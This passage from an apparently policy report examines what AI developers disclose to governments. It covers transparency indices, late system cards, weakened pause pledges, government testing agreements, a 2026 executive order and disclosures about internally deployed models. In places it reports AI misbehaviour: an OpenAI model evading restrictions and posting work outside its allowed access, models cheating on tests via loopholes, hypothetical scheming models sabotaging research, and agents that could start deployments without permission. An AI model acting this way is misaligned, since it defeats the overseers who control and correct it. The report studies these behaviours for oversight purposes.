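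For an official worried about dangerous models, the scores on particular topics are more useful than the total. IBM had the highest total, but it does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable systems, and many of the indicators concern labour, energy or the sources of data. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Executive Order 14110 had briefly required developers to report computing power, among other things.

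Companies published many test results but often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which can inflate scores just as seeing an exam paper beforehand can. Outsiders therefore have limited means of checking the published results.

No newer edition seems to have appeared by 13 October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results. California's reporting law has come into force since the 2025 edition and may raise the next scores. Readers would then have to separate what companies chose to publish from what the law required.

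### Promises to notify governments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades a wider range of conduct. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public material and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The index had 37 indicators in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give them.

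No company scored higher than C+. One indicator covers each company's promises to tell governments about serious incidents and dangerous capabilities, and its record of doing so. The table lists those promises beside the grades and overall scores, on a scale where A is 4.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Promise or duty to notify governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | Procedure for reporting serious incidents within the deadlines set by law |
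| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | "Aims" to share information about unmitigated, material risks to public safety |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | Chinese rules on unlawful content and misuse |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | Chinese rules on unlawful content and misuse |
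| xAI | F (0.65) | D | None found |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | Chinese rules on unlawful content and misuse |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | None found |

The firmest entries in the last column come from legislation. Anthropic's procedure implements California's law and the EU AI Act, and the three Chinese companies have to report unlawful content to the authorities. Companies kept discretion in the promises they wrote themselves. Meta, for example, decides when a summary is appropriate.

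OpenAI's entry is the most surprising. The company had no written rule of its own for telling anyone about a dangerous capability or a failure of control inside the company, yet it regularly reports on misuse by outsiders. Between February 2024 and February 2026 it issued nine reports on people who had misused its products, with details of the groups involved, their tactics and the accounts it had closed. Those reports show the company stopping wrongdoing, while reports on its internal incidents would be much less flattering. California's law does require OpenAI to report certain incidents.

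AI companies may share some information with each other instead of publishing it. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another. The forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not say which firms had shared what. A government that is not party to the agreement learns only that the agreement exists.

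The letter grades should be read with some caution. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can be open with governments and still decline to do either. Because the experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't work out how much these two indicators affected the results.

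The questionnaire produced information that was not otherwise public, including OpenAI's answer about notification. Five of the nine companies returned it. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. Its overall grade also fell to F, from D in the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, although one passage of the new report still lists it as C+.

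These grades predate the serious incidents of July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes changes the company made afterwards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development, and monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. These measures might earn a better grade in the next edition, but so far the only evidence for them is OpenAI's own account.

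### System cards that came late or not at all

A yearly index is too infrequent to show that a company published a document a few weeks late. Three cases from 2025 show how such delays happen and how companies explain them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). The company said the release was experimental and it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

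OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and decided not to write a system card for it. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, again without a card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said at the time that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it did not publish a card until 20 August. It appears to have given no public reason for the six-week delay.

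A company's promise to report on important models is worth less if the company also decides, after the event, which models are important. Google decided that a model open to the public was still experimental, and OpenAI decided which of its models were at the frontier. Their explanations are not unreasonable. GPT-4.1 was less capable than other models OpenAI had at the time, and a company that releases many minor versions cannot write a hundred pages about each. Legislators can at least define important models in advance, for instance by the amount of computing power used to train them.

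A company can still publish on time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, the day the model came out. It includes some unfavourable results, such as the model refusing malicious requests in agentic tests less often than the other models evaluated.

Safety frameworks were the most overdue documents in 2026. Mistral and Z.ai both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which included a promise to publish a framework. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that neither had done so. Mistral did not answer the questionnaire. Z.ai did, and it commented on a related unpublished document, its plan for keeping very advanced AI under control. It said the field was changing quickly and many solutions remained uncertain. That is a fair description, but the five companies that have published frameworks face the same uncertainty.

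### Weakened commitments

Companies can also publish a commitment on time and later change it, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would continue without it, which could make the world less safe.

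According to the Future of Life Institute, this was part of a wider retreat. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own. One expert on the panel thought that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

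The effect on visibility is more mixed. A pledge to pause is a promise about conduct, and a company can drop it while disclosing as much as before. Anthropic's rewritten policy removed such a commitment but added safety roadmaps and regular risk reports to what the company publishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a long document dated August, has sections on unreleased models and on what the company redacted.

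Changes to a framework affect disclosure when they move the thresholds at which a developer announces that a model has become dangerous. The August report describes new thresholds for two dangers, automating AI research and developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Both changes may have good technical reasons, but if a company moves a threshold between two models, "below the threshold" may mean something different in each system card, and officials cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the risk has grown.

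Written pledges have also been a poor guide to conduct, with companies doing both less and more than they pledged. OpenAI had weakened its commitment to pause by the time the institute graded it. Within months, though, it had paused some internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, which a reader of its framework in June would not have predicted.

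### What a high score can hide

All three reviews credit companies for publishing and take what they publish largely on trust. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. The problem is greater for judgements than for facts, because a company may report its test results correctly and still draw a conclusion from them that others would dispute.

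In its November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for accelerating AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's figure concerned a different internal model, so it does not prove Anthropic wrong, although Mowshowitz considers the two models close in ability. An index that awards a point for reporting on this risk would give Anthropic the point whether or not its conclusion was correct.

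The people who write the documents may also know things that the documents do not convey. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra, until he resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the remedy had to include their culture as well as rules and laws. He did not accuse OpenAI in that passage of publishing anything false, but a count of documents would miss the problem he described even if every document were complete.

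Testing the models directly gives a partial check. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker in December 2026 that runs its own tests instead of scoring what developers publish. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that one set of tests measured how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google DeepMind had a much better grade than xAI in the July index, but its model did worse on this test, so a better grade for what a company publishes does not guarantee that its models behave better. Still, one test of a lighter model proves little about a whole company, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was among the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions.

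The scores can also be too harsh, because they miss most of what companies tell governments in private. If a developer briefs officials on a new model's ability to attack computer networks and publishes nothing, it may have done what a government would want and still lose points. When the White House study gave credit for a testing agreement, it could count only the agreement, because the company and the institute exchanged the results in confidence. Government testers could, without revealing secrets, fill some of this gap by confirming which companies had given them information on each kind of risk, and when.

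## What governments have learned by testing models under voluntary agreements

Much of the private exchange between companies and governments that published scores don't cover takes place under testing agreements. CAISI made its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST announced at the same time that CAISI had renegotiated the first two to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

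For 21 months, officials had agreements giving them access to only two companies' models. Until the new agreements, the US government had not reviewed Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok before release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Meta, which also trains frontier models, was not among the five labs.

The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. CAISI is the companies' main point of contact in the federal government, but specialists from other agencies also take part in evaluations and give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

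### What testers get that a written report cannot give them

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Suppose testers ask the version sold to customers 100 questions about attacking computer networks, and it refuses 95 of them. That result shows how well the refusals work, but not what the model could do if someone bypassed them. If a version without safeguards then answers 80 of the same questions correctly, the testers know that the product is safe only while its safeguards hold. If someone steals the weights, only the second result is relevant, because the thief can remove the safeguards.

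A company could report both results, but officials would have to trust its choice of questions, its marking and the effort it put in. Effort is particularly hard to judge from a document, because a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Officials with access to the model can rephrase the questions, give it better tools or more time, and see whether the score rises.

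The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which can produce knowledge that the company does not have. An evaluator testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon has to know which of the model's answers are right, and much of that knowledge is secret. A developer without access to those secrets could not write or grade the test, so a law requiring the developer to disclose everything it knew would not reveal the result.

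These advantages come from access to the model, so a statute could also provide them by requiring developers to supply the same versions for the same tests. Compelling useful help from the engineers who know how to get the best performance from a model would be harder, because a company could comply by delivering the model with few instructions. Under an agreement, the company has some reason to help, because the testers may find faults that it would want to fix. NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the purposes of the agreements.

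The announcement gives little detail about results. It reports more than 40 completed evaluations, which averages about two a month if they all took place after August 2024. But NIST's total includes both released and unreleased models, and is not broken down by company or type of risk. The announcement also doesn't say how often testers found something that the developer had missed or underrated, which would be the best measure of what testing adds to a company's own reports. The announcement is good evidence that companies hand over sensitive versions of their models, but much weaker evidence of what officials learned from them.

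### What officials knew about Claude Mythos Preview, and when

More is public about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public, but gave more than 40 companies and other organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

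Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's "full capabilities" before any external release, according to a statement quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services. Çelebi (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed on the record, the week after the announcement, that the company had briefed the administration.

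Officials also held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and two security companies before the rollout, according to a heise online report citing CNBC's anonymous sources.

No federal law required these briefings. Anthropic, the main source for them, says only that they took place before the release, not how long before. With several weeks' notice, officials could have arranged tests and warned the operators of vulnerable systems, but a day or two would have left time for little more than preparing for questions.

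#### A briefing without access

Agencies that knew about the model could not always use it. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to Mythos, although other government agencies were using it, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that collects foreign electronic intelligence. Anthropic briefed federal agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, mainly on how to defend their systems, and the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). In June, Defense One (2026) cited a report published the week before by the news site Nextgov/FCW that agency access to the model was imminent. Some federal technology leaders were also complaining that the White House's cyber office had not told them enough about how to use the model.

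CISA, the government's main civilian cyber defense agency, had therefore known about the model for weeks, and probably for about two months, without being able to try it. A count of disclosures would show that Anthropic told CISA before the launch, but not that CISA had no way to check what Anthropic said.

Governments had some reason to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) concluded that Mythos was both a real advance and partly theatre. Fort's result on one flaw does not refute Anthropic's claim to have found thousands, but it shows why a briefing from the seller is a poor basis for policy. NSA officials could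 run the model on problems they chose, while officials who had only heard the briefing had to take Anthropic's word or rely on outsiders such as Fort.

#### What the case proves about voluntary disclosure

Mythos is probably the best example of a company warning a government early about a dangerous capability, and the warning affected policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May, reported that Mythos had softened the administration's full-speed approach to AI. Within two months of the Mythos announcement, the president had signed an order on testing such models.

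But Anthropic had good reasons to give this warning, because it was about to announce the model anyway and the capability that alarmed officials also made the model valuable to customers. Economic theory predicts disclosure in such a case, so the warning is weak evidence of whether a company would disclose that it had lost control of a model during training.

### The executive order of June 2026

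President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House text describes a voluntary arrangement with four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's cyber capabilities with a classified threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
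4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

The process starts only if a developer comes forward. Because the threshold is secret, a developer that doesn't come forward may not know whether its model would have qualified, and outsiders can't tell whether a model is missing from the scheme because it was too weak or because its developer did not ask. Officials could judge the reason more confidently if public tests showed roughly what the model could do, but they would then need the voluntary scheme less.

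The threshold also measures only cyber capabilities. A model mediocre at attacking computers but able to help a novice make a biological weapon would not meet it. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreement with the developer, so the older arrangement remains important for dangers the order does not cover.

#### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

The administration considered stronger terms. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made the review mandatory. By 20 May, according to Axios's sources, the draft was voluntary and asked companies to share models at least 90 days before public release. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, based on a leaked text, described the window as "up to 90 days" before wider release. Trump called off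 the signing on 21 May. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* summarises press reports that companies had pushed to cut the window to 14 days.

| Version | Length of access | Counted back from |
|---|---|---|
| Draft described to Axios | At least 90 days | Public release |
| Draft leaked to Gizmodo | Up to 90 days | Wider release |
| Companies' request | 14 days | Release |
| Signed order | Up to 30 days | Release to other trusted partners |

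The difference between "at least" and "up to" may matter more than the number of days. "At least 90 days" sets a minimum, but "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a company could give officials a model three days before its partners received it and still comply with the order.

When the window starts also matters, and it may make the signed order less of a retreat than it looks. Anthropic gave Mythos to its partners in early April and released a public version with more safeguards about nine weeks later. Thirty days before the partners' access would have been early March, about 90 days before the public release. The 30-day and 90-day windows can therefore open at almost the same time if a company releases a model in stages, but officials would have 30 days at most if the model goes straight to the public.

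Thirty days is probably enough to repeat a developer's main tests and try some new ones, but it is short for a trial that measures how much a model helps people with a long laboratory task. It also leaves little time to fix whatever the testers find. If they discovered a serious weakness on day 25, the developer would have to choose between delaying the launch and launching on time without the fix, and the order gives officials no power to influence that choice.

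A law firm argues in an analysis on Mondaq (2026) that participation in the scheme, though voluntary on paper, may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. If so, this pressure could bring in reluctant companies without a statute. It would be less effective at securing their full cooperation, since a company can join for appearances and hand over its models as late as possible.

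### The framework that the White House did not publish

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers, and they finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House decided not to release it. On 4 August, officials took staff from selected companies through the text, and uninvited companies did not learn what was in it.

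The framework's contents are known only through anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day. They said it would cover closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but gave no clear definition of either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model. During the review, the framework would limit which employees could use the model and require a high-security environment and detailed access logs.

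A developer that doubts the government's security has a good excuse not to share its models, because a government copy is one more copy for a spy to steal. The security rules weaken that excuse by requiring strict storage and access logs.

Other parts of the framework reduce what officials will see. It leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify them. Testing before release matters more for these models, because a company can withdraw a closed model if testers later find a danger, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The omission is less serious while open models trail the best closed ones, since officials will already have seen similar abilities, but it would matter a great deal if an open model took the lead. Axios' sources also expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

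Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release. The technical argument is that a developer may change a model considerably in its last months of training, so tests of an early version can be out of date by the launch. But a nearly finished model may already have been in internal use for months, so testing it then comes late for the risks of internal use. CAISI's agreements are less restrictive in this respect, since the centre has evaluated models that remained unreleased.

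On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published the framework, and it does not seem to have done so by early December. In October, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Liu proposes having federally funded research centres that already hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers check the method without making it public. This would meet the government's concern that a published benchmark would help adversaries or let developers train their models to pass.

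### Limits of a tester that cannot insist

CAISI has no legal power to demand a model, obtain a company's documents or delay a release. The companies can withdraw from their agreements at any time. As The Next Web notes, a developer that discovered a dangerous capability could lawfully release the model without submitting it to CAISI. Several draft bills would give CAISI permanent authority and make evaluation compulsory, so the companies have some reason to cooperate while those bills could still pass.

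The centre would also struggle to test everything that companies offered. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Next Web puts its staff at nearly 200. Frontier developers employ thousands of researchers. The centre's budget and staff figures are hard to reconcile, because they would leave about $50,000 a year per person for salaries, computing and everything else. Either the staff is much smaller or other parts of the government pay some of its costs.

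Even with more money, governments would find AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, harder to test than models that answer questions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. An older test would check only whether the agent had booked the right flight, but the agent might have made a huge mistake on the way that only someone who examined every step would notice. There is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Access to a model may not be enough for government testers, who also need complete records of what it did and people with time to read them.

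#### Results that stay inside the government

CAISI used to publish reports on some of the models it reviewed. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause the reports while they carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue its evaluations internally. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre was no longer publishing its research.

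On 24 November, however, the centre asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability that an AI system gives its user, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) The guidance can help other evaluators run such tests, but it does not replace findings about particular models.

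Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to share, and federal testers still know the results. But state regulators, members of Congress and allied officials cannot use unpublished findings or compare CAISI's results with a developer's system card. That comparison would be one of the few independent checks on what companies publish. Even a one-line public notice of whether CAISI broadly agreed with a developer's conclusions would provide part of that check.

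#### Cooperation during a political dispute

Anthropic briefed officials about Mythos while it was suing part of the same government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued in March, and the case was still unresolved in June.

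Anthropic kept talking to civilian and intelligence officials throughout, and the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos model even though the NSA's parent department had blacklisted the company. This is encouraging evidence that voluntary cooperation can continue, because Anthropic had a clear motive to stop and did not. But the evidence covers only one company over a few months, when Anthropic needed support elsewhere in the government.

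The dispute did more visible damage on the government's side. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI, reportedly because of his connection with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings in deference to the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

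Companies may also fear how officials will use what they learn. The June order gives the government a say in who receives a powerful model first. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A developer that shares this fear may still hand over its models, since refusing would be conspicuous, but it would have more reason to withhold rough early warnings, which no agreement specifies and officials would not know they had missed.

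#### Access for allied governments

Other governments depend on the same companies, and American arrangements can affect what they see. When the draft order had a window of up to 90 days, Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported a source as saying it was unclear whether a company sharing a model with Washington could also share it with allies that wanted to run their own safety tests. The signed order shortened the possible delay but did not settle the question. Foreign testers would come after the federal review if they count as "trusted partners", and the text does not explain when they could begin if they don't.

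In August, after the framework was complete, it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Earlier, during the Mythos rollout, European authorities had asked for access to the model to defend their own networks, while the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access beyond its first partners. By June, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to partners in other countries. Timely access for foreign governments had depended on the White House's willingness to allow it as well as Anthropic's willingness to share the model.

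## What companies disclose about models they use only internally

Testing a model shortly before release gives officials little information about the period when only the company's staff were using it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

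### Why internal use matters before release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, predicts that the companies building the most advanced AI systems will use them internally first. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable labour. A company that automates some of that labour can build a better model sooner, then use that model to automate more. This favours whichever company is already ahead and gives it a reason to release less, so that competitors learn less about its progress.

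Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, for AI research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that such a model could plant flaws in code, distort safety research or poison the training data of later models. The second danger is that a company whose progress suddenly accelerated could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

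Both scenarios are speculative, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal deployment. But officials have reason to want the information even if they accept neither scenario, because internal use affects how soon new capabilities arrive. If they expect a dangerous capability in twelve months but internal models double the pace of research, they have six months to prepare.

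Public benchmarks cannot show whether this is happening. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that measuring the effect requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. CSET's expert workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, described that evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular measurements instead, for example of how much research spending goes on capital and whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work.

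### Fifteen questions for companies

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions about internally deployed models. Their definition includes any model that a company uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Kwon and Casper's definition covers only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Under this narrower definition, a model no longer counts once the company releases it, though the company may still use it for the same internal work.

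| Category | What the company would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on benchmarks relevant to AI research; share of internal computing that runs them; how their abilities differ from public models | Outsiders can follow progress and spot sudden jumps | Rivals learn about research strategy and may speed up in response |
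| Usage | Which tasks models do; how long they work without human steering; share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews, and how | Outsiders can judge how much damage an internal failure could do | Rivals learn working methods; weak human oversight attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place; how the company tried to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and ease of monitoring | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade safeguards |
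| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; behaviour the company watches for and its planned responses; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Outsiders can judge whether the company manages the risk adequately | Poor practices harm its reputation, so it may avoid looking for them |

Information about computing power can be both useful and sensitive. A model can often do more when it has more computing power for each task, so an internal model may be more capable than its training alone would suggest. But if a company disclosed a large shift of computing power to internal work, rivals might conclude that they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose resolving most such conflicts by having companies publish a high-level summary and give the details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators.

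They would give priority to four questions that they think are useful and cost companies little:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and by what method?

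Companies' disclosures about their internal models would be hard to check. Charnock and colleagues concede that a company could understate the risks of a model no outsider can examine, but they think it would have little incentive to mislead, because a written report would count against it if the truth came out. However, this is a weak deterrent when the company is unlikely to be found out.

### Anthropic's risk reports and automation index

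Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the reports cover internal models only when Anthropic determines that the models could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic published the first of these reports in February 2026. METR reviewed its section on automated research and had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that, based only on the evidence in the original report, the reviewers would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys on internal use. An honest report can therefore contain too little evidence to support its conclusion.

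The August report disclosed two unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* summarises Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos 5 and Model 2 as somewhat more capable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release. The public therefore learned about Model 2, but not how many other models Anthropic had decided it did not need to mention.

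The report also disclosed a safety lapse that Anthropic had little commercial reason to volunteer. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where people rate a model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The disclosure is evidence that companies sometimes volunteer unflattering information, although it came about four months after the lapse ended.

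On 17 September, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Its scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where no human takes part. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic had examined Slack messages and other work records to place each area of research on the scale. Anthropic rated 26% of the work AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

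These figures come much closer than a benchmark score to what a government needs to know about the pace of development. Anthropic acknowledged that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's own work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic also suggested that other developers could produce the same index from their own data and have outsiders validate it, Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Until they do, officials can learn more from the change in Anthropic's score than from its level, if the company keeps its method the same.

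Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. There were more than a billion decisions that month, so it must have blocked more than 21,000. A second system reviewed records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those records reached a human.

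A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. Stress tests can help tell which, so Charnock and colleagues ask about them. They cite a three-week exercise in which David Rein of METR attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

The figures also cover a system that had recently changed. In August, Anthropic described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* how it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Much of that use had presumably not been monitored this way before.

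### OpenAI's account of a model it paused

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that the same model had behaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. The model could work on its own for very long periods, and when a restriction blocked it, it often looked for a way round. In one case it got past the limits on its outside access and posted its work on a public website.

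OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

The account is candid and detailed, and it describes several of the failures that the new safeguards missed. But OpenAI published it several weeks after staff had resumed using the model. Independent researchers could not question the new safeguards before OpenAI relied on them, and OpenAI itself ran the tests that justified its decision. The public heard about the model's mathematical success two months before it heard about the failures, as economic theory would predict.

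OpenAI argued in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside AI companies, and that disclosing particular risks, incidents and safeguards is not enough.

### What Google, Meta and xAI have disclosed

Google and Meta seem to have published much less, and most of the public evidence about their internal models comes from an invited review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR private information on how staff used and monitored AI, and access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that would have been hard to shut down.

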